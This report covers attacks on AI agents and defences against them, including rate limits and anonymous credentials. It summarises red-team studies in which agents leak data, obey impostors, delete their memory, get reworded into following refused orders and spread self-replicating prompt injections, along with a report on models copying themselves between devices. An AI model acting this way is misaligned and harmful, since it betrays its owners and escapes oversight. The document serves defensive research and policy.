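### Two weeks of attacks on six agents

In February 2026, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026, *Agents of Chaos*). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or the open-weight model Kimi K2.5. They could send email, chat with people and each other, and run almost any command on their own virtual machines. Each had an owner, but the other researchers could message it too.

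The paper presents eleven case studies, most of them failures. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number contained in an email, then forwarded the entire email with the number in it. Another agent recognized an impostor who had copied its owner's display name, because the account behind the name was different. When the impostor opened a new private channel, the agent accepted the name, deleted its memory files and handed over administrative access.

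In the case closest to a lasting hijack, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a set of rules for its chat server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The proposal was harmless, but the researcher could edit the rules at any time and used them to give the agent new orders. The agent refused about half the time, but the researcher reworded each refused order until it complied. The agent removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the link with another agent without being told to, which gave the researcher a possible way to give that agent orders too.

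Some attacks failed completely. In one, a researcher asked an agent to broadcast a disguised message telling other agents to leak data, but the agent decoded the message and refused to send it.

One successful attack in a study like this is enough to prove that a weakness exists, but the study cannot estimate how often attacks succeed. A failed attack also doesn't prove that an agent is safe. Several researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. The setup was riskier than necessary because it let untrusted people message the agents directly, against the guidance for OpenClaw, the agents' software. A tenant's agent that takes orders only through its user's own app would be less exposed to impostors, but it would still have to read web pages and emails.

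### What happened with OpenClaw and Moltbook

OpenClaw, free software that runs an agent on the user's own computer, became very popular in early 2026. Users can extend it with add-ons from a public registry called ClawHub. By February 5, security researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious add-ons to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had published 677 of them, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). Many had names similar to those of popular add-ons, and the attackers inflated download counts and ratings to move them up the listings. The add-ons stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI services. To publish one, an attacker needed only a short description file and an account more than a week old.

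Other counts differ widely. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) mentions 335 malicious add-ons and a registry of more than 5,700. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a count of over 800, about 20% of the registry, but also a survey of several registries that confirmed malicious behavior in only 157 of 98,380 add-ons. The registry was growing quickly, and counting every add-on from a suspicious account as malicious gives a higher number than testing what each one does. The number of victims also depends on how many people install each add-on. *After the Party* (2026) found that the most popular 10% of ClawHub's add-ons received 47% of all downloads, so one malicious add-on among them could do more damage than hundreds that few people install.

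Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, launched in late January. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz reports finding a key in the site's public code that gave access to its entire database. Anyone with the key could take over the Moltbook account of any of the 1.5 million registered agents, which belonged to only about 17,000 people. They could also rewrite posts that thousands of agents were reading, which would have been an efficient way to deliver a prompt injection. Moltbook fixed the last of the vulnerabilities about three hours after Wiz first reported the problem. Another researcher had independently found the same weakness, so an attacker could have too.

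MacCleery reports that researchers identified about 500 Moltbook posts with hidden instructions, including some for agents to transfer money. MacCleery also reports that OpenClaw fetched new instructions from the internet every four hours and carried them out without notifying the user. Malware often works this way, with infected computers regularly contacting a server for instructions. Whoever controls the address that agents check for instructions can control all of those agents.

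### When an infection grows

A hijacked agent might also pass the attack on, for example by adding the hidden instructions to its emails to other people's agents. Whether that infection grows depends on R, the average number of other agents that each hijacked agent takes over before someone cleans it:

R = c × v × p × d

In this formula, c is the number of agents a hijacked agent contacts each day, v is the share of those that run vulnerable software, p is the chance that a contact with a vulnerable agent succeeds, and d is the number of days until cleanup. If a hijacked agent contacts four others a day, half of them are vulnerable, 10% of attempts on the vulnerable ones succeed and cleanup takes four days, then R is 0.8.

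| Situation | R |
|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.8 |
| All agents run the same vulnerable software | 1.6 |
| Cleanup takes eight days | 1.6 |
| Agents contact each other twice as often | 1.6 |
| All three changes together | 6.4 |
| Shared software and frequent contact, but cleanup within a day | 0.8 |

If each hijacked agent infects an average of 0.8 others, an attacker who hijacks 100 agents directly will end up with about 500 in total, because each round of infections is smaller than the one before. If the average is 1.6, the tenth round alone adds about 11,000. Growth slows later as fewer vulnerable agents remain.

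Each change in the table is likely as agents become more common. Popular products put the same model and software in millions of homes, agents increasingly deal with other agents, and people who run their own software often postpone updates. The last row shows that even with shared software and frequent contact, the infection dies out if cleanup takes one day instead of eight.

### Spread in experiments and in the wild

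*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) measured something close to p. In its main test of long-distance spread, two agents exchanged messages, then lost their memory of the conversation and kept only their files. An infected agent then met an uninfected one, and the process repeated down a chain. The researchers had a language model rewrite the infectious messages repeatedly and kept the versions that spread best. Some messages were only requests for a file advertising a cryptocurrency, while others led agents to delete a user's files.

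Agents that had copied a message into their core instruction file infected 55% of the agents they met. Under the epidemic model, the message would spread if each infected agent met at least two others before being cleaned up. Agents that had saved it in an ordinary file infected only 17%, mostly because they failed to pass it on, so each would have to meet at least six others for the message to spread.

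The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions protected it almost completely, even against messages designed to overcome the warning. Agents with work to do were also less likely to spread a message, because their tasks distracted them.

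OpenAI found a related weakness with GPT-Red, its automated system for finding attacks. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that planted text made an agent carry out a harmful task and copy the text into its outgoing email or files. OpenAI saw this only in simulations, and its published examples show one agent copying the text but do not show the copy infecting a second agent. Scientists have also built a prototype worm that uses AI to learn as it spreads, according to *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026).

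Outside the laboratory, however, Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts to spread such messages in real Moltbook activity, but no evidence that any had been very successful. Their own messages failed on a private imitation of the site, where agents were more suspicious and other posts diluted the message. They concluded that the risk is real but currently limited.

Most of the documented harm from OpenClaw came from a common source. If 10,000 people install the same malicious add-on, the attacker gets 10,000 agents even if no agent infects another. Inspecting add-ons before publication would therefore have prevented more of the known harm than stopping infection between agents.

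### Cutting botnets off from their controllers

A botnet is a network of compromised devices that belong to many people but are controlled by one attacker. Defenders have fought botnets for more than twenty years, partly by shutting down the servers that send commands to the devices. In November 2008, two internet companies disconnected McColo, a California hosting company that several large spam botnets relied on. Worldwide spam fell by more than half almost at once, but it returned to roughly its old level within months because the computers were still infected and their controllers needed only a new host.

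Conficker, a worm that appeared the same month, was harder to cut off. It infected millions of Windows computers through a flaw Microsoft had fixed about a month earlier. Each infected computer generated a list of web addresses every day and checked some of them for orders, so the attackers needed to control only one address on the list. Security companies and the organizations that manage web addresses worked together to register or block the addresses in advance. A later version generated 50,000 addresses a day, and blocking them required cooperation in more than 100 countries.

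The defenders largely succeeded in taking control of Conficker from its creators, but most of the infected machines still had to be cleaned. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten's *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) found that nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, and that national centers set up to help people clean their computers had made no visible difference.

Police went further with Emotet, which had infected 1.6 million systems by the time of its takedown in January 2021, according to MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*. They seized its servers and used them to send infected computers an update that removed the malware in April, but criminals had rebuilt the botnet by November. Emotet searched victims' inboxes for conversations they had not answered and replied in their names, so the malicious message seemed to come from someone the recipient knew. A hijacked agent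 with access to email could do the same, and its user expects it to write replies.

### Cleaning the machines

Mirai, which appeared in 2016, infected cameras, video recorders and home routers by trying about 60 common factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, a 2017 study by Antonakakis and colleagues, found that Mirai took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours and peaked at about 600,000. Restarting a device removed the malware, but Mirai could soon reinfect it if the password stayed the same. In the epidemic model, a restart shortens d but leaves v unchanged. Many manufacturers had no way to send their devices an update, and owners had little reason to look for one because an infected camera still worked.

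Internet providers were in a better position to help, since they could identify the customer behind an infected address. Van Eeten and colleagues' 2010 study for the OECD, *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, used the sources of spam to estimate where infected computers were. About half were on the networks of 50 providers, out of tens of thousands worldwide. Many of the 50 were large, well-known companies, so governments could make real progress by persuading or requiring a few dozen firms to act.

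*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin et al., 2019) tested responses to Mirai infections with a Dutch internet provider. When the provider restricted infected customers' connections and explained how to fix the problem, 92% of the infections were gone within two weeks. An email alone had no observable effect compared with sending nothing. A provider of AI agents that finds signs of hijacking should probably pause the agent's riskier abilities and explain why in the app, instead of relying on an email that the hijacked agent might read first.

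### One switch for millions of agents

Nobody could repair every home computer that Conficker had infected. But if an agent depends on a model in a provider's data center, the provider can change or disconnect the model without waiting for the user. After its own testing found a new class of prompt injections, OpenAI gave the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas a newly trained model and stronger safeguards. OpenAI has also used GPT-Red to train its production models, and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as an earlier model on the company's hardest test of direct prompt injection. In the epidemic model, better training lowers p, and a fast update lowers d for every user at once.

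If 35,000 of 35 million agents were hijacked, shutting them all down would interrupt 999 innocent users for each hijacked agent it stopped. If the provider knew how the attack worked, it could do less damage by disabling one add-on or temporarily blocking outgoing messages.

The central switch can also fail. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. An AI provider can limit that danger by updating 1% of agents first and watching for problems, but during an attack, waiting gives the infection more time to spread. An attacker who gained control of the update system could reach every agent without relying on agents to infect each other. Moltbook showed on a small scale how one mistake at a central service can expose all its users.

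A provider or government might abuse the same power. In one case in *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher asked an agent running on Kimi K2.5 about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai. The provider's system cut the answer off with the message "An unknown error occurred", which gave the user no way to tell that the topic was the problem. A city that wanted to stop a tenants' union from protesting could claim that the union's agents were hijacked and ask the provider to disable them. Providers could make such abuse harder by publishing the grounds for an emergency shutdown, notifying affected users and letting an outside body review the decision afterwards.

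The provider cannot control agents that run on open-weight models on their owners' computers. These agents are safer from a bad update or a political order, but a hijacked one may stay hijacked until its owner notices. OpenClaw is an intermediate case because it runs on the user's computer but can use either a hosted or a local model.

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman warned in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026) that small models may be months away from copying themselves between cheap devices such as television boxes. One small model got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of that size still make mistakes when they combine all the steps, though larger ones completed the whole process in simplified tests. Defenders would have no data center to disconnect, so they would depend on internet providers and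 device manufacturers, as they did with Mirai.

### Why basic security still helps

Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of an AI worm to double over days. At three days per doubling, one infected device would become a million in about two months. MalwareTech notes that the SQL Slammer worm doubled every 8.5 seconds in 2003 and reached almost every vulnerable system in under ten minutes. In 1988, the Morris worm infected 10% of the internet within a day. An AI worm could adapt to unfamiliar devices in ways those worms could not, but earlier worms have spread at least as fast as Zhou and Freeman expect.

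The security researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017 argues on MalwareTech that companies should focus on prevention instead of trying to respond faster than automated attackers. In 2025, attackers took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another one or to gain more powerful access. That time had been falling since before ChatGPT existed. Many companies need days to investigate an alarm and respond, so using AI to read alarms faster would not be enough to protect them. The article recommends giving each account only the access it needs, separating parts of a network, and automatically isolating any computer that shows clear signs of attack.

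The article also says that attacks automated with AI are extremely rare, which is hard to reconcile with the attacks of autumn 2026. Its advice on basic security is better supported, since Britain's NCSC drew the same lesson from those attacks.

Some of this advice is harder to apply to agents. A software update can close the particular flaw that a worm uses, but prompt injection exploits an agent's general ability to follow written instructions. Shapira and colleagues therefore consider prompt injection a structural feature of these systems. Limiting access works better because it does not depend on the model recognizing every attack. OpenAI recommends designing agents on the assumption that people will sometimes mislead them, as a company does when it limits the refunds a customer support worker can give. For the heating complaint, the tenant's agent needs the lease, the relevant emails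 and the housing office's form, but not the tenant's bank password. Withholding the password prevents an attacker who hijacks the agent from stealing it there.

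## Rate limits and what they can bound

A rate limit caps how many requests one account, person or address may make in a given time. It restricts how often a hijacked agent can do the things that withholding a password doesn't prevent. Nobody has to recognize which requests are harmful, but the limit has no effect on activity it doesn't count. In the worst case in the epidemic model, each hijacked agent contacted eight others a day and infected an average of 6.4 before cleanup. If the provider let agents write to only one new contact a day, that average would fall to 0.8 and the infection would die out.

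### The token bucket

Many services enforce rate limits with the token bucket algorithm. Each user has an imaginary bucket that gains tokens at a fixed rate until it is full. When a request arrives, the software adds the tokens due since the last request and checks whether the bucket contains at least one. If so, it removes a token and accepts the request. Otherwise, it delays or refuses the request.

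If the bucket holds B tokens and gains r tokens an hour, the most requests a user can make in t hours is

B + r × t

The refill rate, r, limits how much a user can do over a long period, and the bucket size, B, limits how much they can send at once. Suppose the housing office gives each agent on its booking site one token an hour and is choosing between two bucket sizes.

| | Bucket of 2 | Bucket of 24 |
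|---|---|---|
| Most requests at once from one agent | 2 | 24 |
| Most requests in a week from one agent | 170 | 192 |
| Most requests at once from 1,000 agents | 2,000 | 24,000 |

The weekly totals are similar, but the larger bucket allows a surge 12 times as big. The smaller bucket, however, slows down honest users. An agent that has to load six pages to book a repair can load two immediately, then needs four hours to load the rest.

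A limit of 24 requests a day that resets at midnight would let an agent send 24 requests at 11:59 p.m. and another 24 two minutes later. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company uses a token bucket for software that connects to its models, so capacity returns continuously rather than all at once. Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one per second, in which case a program that sends all 60 in the first second will have some refused. The refusal usually includes how many seconds to wait before trying again.

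OpenAI limits bursts and sustained use separately by giving many subscribers to its agent products one allowance for each five-hour window and another for the week. Subscribers need some of both left to continue. OpenAI dropped the five-hour limit for a time, then restored it for Plus subscribers in August 2026 to manage its computing resources, according to Android Authority's *Bad news* (2026). The more expensive Pro plans were exempt.

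### What to count, and who counts it

A limit can apply to something other than an account, such as a person. In *Apply Responsibly* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, announced that it would accept at most six grant applications a year from any one lead researcher. The table compares six things a limit can count.

| Unit | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
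| Account | OpenAI's allowance for each subscriber | One person can open several accounts |
| Person | NIH's six applications per researcher | The service has to tell people apart |
| Network address | Japanese authorities' block on some addresses during a public consultation | Innocent people may share an address |
| Agent platform | A housing office that accepts 500 complaints a day from one provider's agents | Honest users suffer for what others do |
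| Action | Anthropic's separate limits for creating agents and for reading their results | Some harmful actions need only one request |
| Total load | A housing office that accepts 100 complaints a day from everyone | The 101st complaint may be the most urgent |

Limits on actions are useful when some requests take much more work to handle than others. For its hosted agents, Anthropic lets an organization make 1,200 read requests a minute but only 300 that create something. The housing office could similarly let agents check the status of a complaint every hour but file a new one only once a week.

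Either the provider or the receiving service can set a rate limit. A provider can stop excess requests before they leave its system, but its current limits mostly protect its own computers. A Plus subscriber can send an estimated 350 to 3,000 messages in five hours with GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models. If one message could produce a complaint, a subscriber could send the housing office hundreds of complaints in an afternoon. A clerk would need far longer to handle each complaint than the model took to write it.

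A provider could limit how many complaints its agents send to one office each day. But if three providers each allowed 50 a day, an office that can close 100 cases a day could still receive 150. A limit on total load therefore has to come from the office or from an agreement among the providers.

### Six grant applications and three books

NIH introduced its cap after finding that AI tools had helped some researchers submit more than 40 applications in a single round, according to its notice (NIH, 2025). The cap took effect in September 2025 and exempts most training and conference grants. In 2024, only 1.3% of applicants submitted more than the six applications it allows.

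The total number of applications kept growing anyway. NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) reports a record 33,640 applications for the round that ended in May 2026, and more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round even before the small-business deadlines. To cope, NIH reviewers now discuss 30% to 35% of applications at most meetings instead of about half.

The total might have grown even more without the cap, so this doesn't prove that the cap failed. Applications were also rising for other reasons. DrugMonkey (2026), in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*, writes that success rates fell from about 20% to about 13% in the 2025 fiscal year, largely because NIH changed how it funds multiyear grants. Researchers then resubmitted many good proposals that had missed out. The number of applicants had also begun to rise before the cap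 existed, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*.

But the cap could not have reduced the total much. If the 1.3% of applicants above the limit had averaged ten applications each and everyone else 1.5, cutting the first group to six would have removed only about 3% of all applications. Three rounds a year as large as the one in May 2026 would bring in about 101,000 applications, which about 17,000 researchers could produce without any of them leading more than six.

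The cap is also easy to get round on a small scale, because it counts only applications that a researcher leads. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) confirms that co-investigators have no limit. A laboratory head who has reached the cap of six can therefore ask a colleague to lead the seventh application.

The cap hurts some honest researchers more than others. UC Davis warned that it would most hurt staff whose salaries depend on outside grants. If each application has an independent 20% chance of success, a researcher who submits six has about a 74% chance of winning at least one grant. At a 13% success rate, that chance falls to about 57%, and the cap prevents the researcher from making up the difference by applying more often.

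Amazon's cap on self-published books is much looser. In September 2023, the company lowered it to three new titles a day per publisher. Publishers Weekly reported that Amazon had not seen a spike in titles, wanted to protect against abuse and expected the cap to affect very few publishers, who could ask for an exception. Gizmodo's *Amazon Restricts Authors to Self-Publishing Three Books a Day* adds that an earlier limit was higher, but Amazon would not disclose it. At three a day, one account can still publish 1,095 books a year. The cap stops someone from uploading thousands of books overnight, but there seems to be no public measurement of its effect on the number or quality of books.

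### The price of getting round a limit

Someone who wants to exceed a limit on accounts can buy more accounts. The cost, C, is

C = (V / L) × P

where V is the volume they want, L is the limit for each account, and P is the price of an account. If the landlord's rival wants to send 300 complaints and the office accepts one per account, the rival needs 300 accounts. At a limit of ten, 30 are enough.

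Accounts that require only a phone number are cheap. Sellers use many SIM cards to receive the text messages that websites send to verify new users, and the University of Cambridge tracks their prices in an index that covers hundreds of sites. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* gives average prices of 8 cents for Facebook, 12 cents for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp. At those prices, 300 accounts would cost the rival $24 to $306. Verification is almost as cheap in the United States and United Kingdom as in Russia, but costs more in Japan and Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID.

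Even these prices can overstate the cost. *Identity Amortization* (2026) points out that several accounts can share one resource, such as a SIM card. Using older prices from a study of Google accounts, it estimates that a single account costs about 15 cents, including 14 cents for phone verification. If five accounts share a 14-cent SIM card, the card costs about 3 cents per account. An honest tenant who needs only one account pays more per account than the rival does. The office could close this gap by counting complaints per phone number, so that a second account on the same number adds nothing to the count.

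Stronger checks raise P much further. *SoK* (2023), a review of ways to verify online users, lists fake identity documents at $200 each. If the office inspected a document for every account and each fake worked only once, 300 accounts would cost $60,000. But some honest tenants have no valid document.

The office can also lower L for new accounts. Anthropic gives new organizations lower limits until they build up a history of normal use, partly to prevent fraud. If a new account could send one complaint a month and an established one ten, the rival would need ten times as many new accounts as established ones to send the same number of complaints. The rival could still open accounts early and let them age.

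The strength of a limit therefore depends on how much accounts cost. If 300 invented complaints are worth $1,000 to the rival and each account can file only one, accounts must cost more than $3.33 each to make the plan unprofitable.

### Problems that rate limits leave alone

Limits on each person would not help the housing office in the first cold week of the year, because all 5,000 tenants would be within them. A limit on total requests would protect the office, but the office would then have to choose which honest tenants to turn away.

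Rate limits also would not shorten the submissions of more than 4,000 pages that Schmitz and colleagues found in German social courts. They might make submissions longer, because people who can file only once have a reason to include everything. A page limit would address length more directly, but it could hurt claimants whose cases really are complicated.

Some harm needs only one request. A tenant has to submit a forged lease only once, and a hijacked agent can send a user's bank details to a stranger in a single email. Rate limits can reduce how many leases or emails follow, which matters for fraud but makes little difference if the first request helps someone cause a pandemic.

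Limiting a whole platform creates a different problem, because it also blocks honest users. Suppose one provider's agents send the office 1,000 complaints a day, 20 of them invented, and the office accepts only 500, chosen at random. It turns away about 490 honest complaints to block about ten invented ones, and the other ten still get through. The office has more reason to limit a whole platform in an emergency, such as when one provider's agents are sending thousands of faulty requests a minute and nobody can yet tell which users' agents are sending them.

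### Ways to share out what there is

When honest demand exceeds capacity, the office has to decide who waits or goes without. If it serves everyone in order, people wait longer. This works if the surge is short, but people who file by hand after work will be behind those whose agents filed at midnight. If only 200 repair appointments were left before Christmas, the fastest agents would take them all within seconds. Serving urgent cases first is fairer, but it gives tenants a reason to exaggerate, so the office has to check what they say.

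Prices that vary with time encourage people to move requests to quieter hours. Anthropic has tried something similar with allowances. For two weeks in March 2026, it doubled them outside weekday peak hours (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026). It also made sessions use up their allowance faster at peak times. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that about 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before, but only about 2% of those on the most expensive plan. Anthropic removed the peak-hour reduction for individual subscribers to its coding agent after securing more computing capacity (*Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*).

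Agents are well suited to prices that vary by time of day because they can send a request at 3 a.m. while their users sleep. But if the price drops at a fixed hour, thousands of agents may wait and then send their requests at once, so the price should fall gradually. Varying prices also favor people who can pay to go first. A tenant whose heating fails on a Monday morning can't wait for a discount, so an office would have to exempt emergencies.

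A refundable deposit costs honest people less than a fee does. Suppose the office takes $10 with each complaint and returns it unless an inspector finds that the complaint was invented. The rival could lose $3,000 on 300 complaints. If inspectors wrongly reject 5% of honest complaints, an honest tenant loses an average of 50 cents per complaint. But the tenant still needs $10 upfront, and the office would profit from rejecting complaints unless the money went elsewhere. Deposits also do little to reduce the number of complaints in the cold week, since 5,000 tenants with valid complaints can all expect their money back.

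A lottery is better at sharing out a fixed number of places. If the office draws 200 names from 10,000 requests, each tenant has a 2% chance however fast their agent is, and tenants gain nothing by checking constantly. But a family without heating has the same chance as someone with a dripping tap. The office could give urgent cases more tickets. If 1,000 households without heating got five tickets each and everyone else got one, those households' chances would rise to about 7% and the others' would fall to about 1.4%. Fake entries are harder to deal with. If one person added 300 invented tenants to an ordinary draw of 10,000, they would win about six of the 200 appointments on average, so a lottery also needs a way to limit each person to one entry.

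## Counting people without identifying them

Any per-person limit, such as one lottery entry each, requires a way to count people. If every website did this by checking identification, nobody could read about an illness or criticize an employer online without leaving a record under their own name. In US states that require age checks, over 60% of the sites that carry them out use the same company, which often collects a face photo, a government ID and the name of the site the person wants to visit, according to research cited in Porcelli's *Clear Human Web* (2026).

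An anonymous credential is a cryptographic token that proves its holder is within a limit without revealing who the holder is. The cryptography is well advanced, but deciding who should ensure that each person gets only one credential is much harder.

### Why websites can no longer tell users apart

Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) gives the example of someone asking an agent to order a pepperoni pizza for less than $20. The agent runs in an AI company's data center, where it opens a browser, reads a pizzeria's menu and places the order.

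The pizzeria's website could once treat each network address as roughly one customer. Now thousands of customers' agents may share a few addresses. If one agent attacks the site and the pizzeria blocks its address, the other agents using that address can't order either. Many sites also recognize visitors by their browser fingerprint, a combination of details about their software and device. But agents on one platform run the same software on the same kind of machine, so their fingerprints look alike.

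Picture puzzles, or CAPTCHAs, are no better. People were already solving them for $1 per thousand in 2010, and Porcelli cites a program that passes every challenge of one popular type in no more attempts than a person needs. Even a puzzle that only people could solve couldn't be used to count them, because someone who solved 300 puzzles would be counted as 300 people.

AI platforms can at least identify themselves. With Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard, a platform adds a cryptographic signature to each request, much as DKIM does for email. OpenAI, Google, Amazon Web Services and Cloudflare already sign requests from their platforms, according to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026). The pizzeria can then tell OpenAI's agents from an impostor's, but it can't tell one OpenAI user from another. Cloudflare opposes giving each user a separate signature because sites could use it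 to track people.

### Signing a number without seeing it

Privacy Pass, a standard that researchers first developed in 2018, lets a site limit users it cannot identify. For the pizza order, it could work like this:

1. The user logs in to the AI platform, which allows each user 100 tokens an hour.
2. For each token, the agent picks a long random number, disguises it and sends it to an issuer, the organization that signs tokens.
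3. The issuer signs the disguised number. The agent removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number.
4. The agent attaches one number and its signature to each request. The pizzeria checks that the signature is valid and that nobody has used the number before.

The disguise relies on a property of RSA, a common signature method. Suppose the issuer's private key is 7 and its public key is the pair 3 and 33. To sign a number, the issuer raises it to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. Anyone can check a signature by raising it to the 3rd power and dividing by 33. The remainder should be the original number.

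The agent needs a signature on 5. It picks a random number, 2, and multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The issuer signs 7 and returns 28. The agent divides 28 by 2 and gets 14, the signature the issuer would have produced for 5. The pizzeria can confirm this, since 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.

The issuer has seen only 7 and 28, and the pizzeria only 5 and 14. Even if they compare records, they can't match the two pairs, because a different random number would have connected the issuer's pair to a different token. Real keys are more than 600 digits long, so nobody can work out the private key by trial and error.

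The signature doesn't hide everything. If an agent fetches a token seconds before it visits the pizzeria, the timing may connect the two events, so the agent should fetch tokens in advance. Ordering also ends the customer's anonymity, because the pizzeria needs a delivery address. The token protects the customer's anonymity before that, while the agent compares menus at ten pizzerias, including the nine it doesn't order from.

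Cloudflare identifies three limits of this design:

- **Cost.** Each token requires about half a kilobyte of messages between the agent and the issuer, so 1,000 requests need about 500 kilobytes.
- **No separate limit for each site.** The agent can spend all 100 tokens at one pizzeria or ten at each of ten. If it used the same token at two pizzerias, they could work out that they had the same visitor.
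- **No way to revoke tokens.** If a prankster's agent orders five fake pizzas before the pizzeria notices, the prankster still has 95 valid tokens, and the pizzeria cannot tell which ones they are.

### One credential for many requests

Two newer designs address these limits. One is the Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC). The agent contacts the issuer once and gets a credential good for, say, 100 requests at each site. *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials Cryptography* (Yun, Wood and Faz-Hernandez, 2026) specifies how each use depends on both a secret the user keeps and public information about the application.

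In simplified form, the agent computes a one-time code from its secret, the pizzeria's name and a number from 1 to 100. It adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the code is correct without revealing the secret. The codes look unrelated, so the pizzeria can't link two visits. But if the agent uses the same number there twice, it produces the same code, and the pizzeria refuses the request. The agent can send many requests at once, and it has a fresh allowance of 100 at the next pizzeria. Nobody can revoke an ARC, so a prankster can use up the full allowance everywhere.

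Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) contain a hidden balance that changes with each use. Suppose the pizzeria gives each new visitor 20 credits and charges one for loading a menu and five for an order that nobody pays for. Before each request, the agent proves that it has enough credits. The pizzeria then deducts the charge and returns a new credential with the lower balance, without seeing the balance. If it could see the balance, it could give one customer an unusual number of credits and recognize that customer on the next visit.

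To prove that a hidden balance is not negative, the agent shows that it can write the balance in binary. A balance of 12 is 1100, or 8 + 4 + 0 + 0. The agent proves that each hidden digit is 0 or 1 and that the digits, each multiplied by its place value, add up to the balance, which is impossible if the balance is negative.

If the pizzeria suspects a prank, it can charge more credits or refuse to return a new credential, so the prankster has none left to use there. But an agent has to wait for each answer before it can send the next request, so Cloudflare suggests combining the designs. The agent would use an ARC once to enter each site and then receive an ACT for that site alone. The pizzeria could cut off a prankster after several suspicious requests without affecting the prankster's access elsewhere.

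Cloudflare measured an early version of each design. The table combines the costs of issuing and checking credentials for 1,000 requests.

| Design | Server time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass with RSA signatures | 2.7 seconds | about 810 kilobytes |
| Privacy Pass with a secret key for checking | 0.16 seconds | about 160 kilobytes |
| ARC | 0.74 seconds | about 290 kilobytes |
| ACT | 1.8 seconds | about 2 megabytes |

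One form of the older design is the most efficient, so the main reason to use ARC or ACT is what they can do. A site needs the issuer's secret key to check either one, so a credential that Cloudflare issues would work only at sites that use Cloudflare. Versions that anyone can check are possible, but they are less efficient.

### What is in use in late 2026

Privacy Pass is widely used, but its successors are mostly still drafts. Cloudflare handles billions of Privacy Pass tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' network addresses. It has published a demonstration of ACT in which an agent spends a voucher for three slices of pizza.

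In June 2026, Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, described a broader design called PACT (Private Access Control Tokens). It grew out of a May workshop with Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others, and Microsoft's Edge team is also involved, according to TechSpot (2026).

PACT relies on what Mozilla calls Anchors, organizations that already know something about a user that an attacker could not easily copy, such as a paid subscription or a long-standing account. Suppose the pizza customer subscribes to a newspaper. The newspaper gives the customer's browser an endorsement, and the agent exchanges it for a credential at the pizzeria. The pizzeria learns that one of the Anchors it trusts endorsed the customer, but not which one, so it doesn't find out what the customer reads. The credential can hold a hidden balance like ACT's, which the pizzeria raises or lowers depending on how the agent behaves.

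Because the pizzeria doesn't know which Anchor endorsed a newcomer, it has to treat all newcomers alike. If it trusts both a bank that checks passports and a website that checks only email addresses, it has to give the bank's customers the same low starting limit as the website's users.

PACT also counts endorsements rather than people. Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) set out the technical plan behind it in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. They calculate that a malicious user who has E endorsements, and who can make X requests before losing a credential, can make X × E requests. With 20 requests per credential and six endorsements, that is 120. A malicious user with a bank account, two subscriptions and a phone contract can therefore make more requests than one with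 only a phone contract.

Mozilla hopes sites will be able to measure how much abuse comes through each Anchor without identifying anyone. The section on this feedback is still marked "TODO" in the July draft.

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), another IETF draft, applies the same ideas to bots in general, such as crawlers. It proposes that bots register with an Anchor, which might require a $100 payment or proof that the operator is a registered company. A site could then limit each bot's requests without knowing which bot it was. This would stop sites from discriminating against particular bots, but also from keeping a list of banned bots or auditing what one bot did.

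Rescorla and Barnes warn that their draft has had little security analysis so far. They also noticed a possible flaw in one of the PACT mechanisms, which did not seem to take the site into account when checking for reused endorsements. An agent that had used its endorsement to order a pizza might then be unable to buy a cinema ticket with it until the next time period. Porcelli identified the same problem.

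### Who can vouch for one person

The cryptography prevents a user from turning one credential into two, but an issuer can still give the same person two credentials, so defending against Sybil attacks depends on somebody who can tell people apart.

| Who vouches | What they check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Device makers | That a phone or computer is genuine | One person can own several devices |
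| AI platforms | That a user has an account | One person can open several accounts |
| Governments | An identity document | The state can refuse or revoke it |
| Biometric systems, such as World | A feature of the body, such as the iris | People have to trust the operator with a scan |

Since 2022, Apple's devices have been able to prove that they are genuine, which lets their owners skip many CAPTCHAs. Google abandoned a more far-reaching plan in 2023. Mozilla objects that if such checks became widespread, people would need expensive hardware from a few companies to use the web, and those companies would decide what software was acceptable. Mozilla may have a commercial interest in objecting, since its browser competes with Apple's and Google's, but Cloudflare has a similar concern even though it supports Apple's system. Cloudflare's test is whether anyone can build their own device and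 browser and still use the web.

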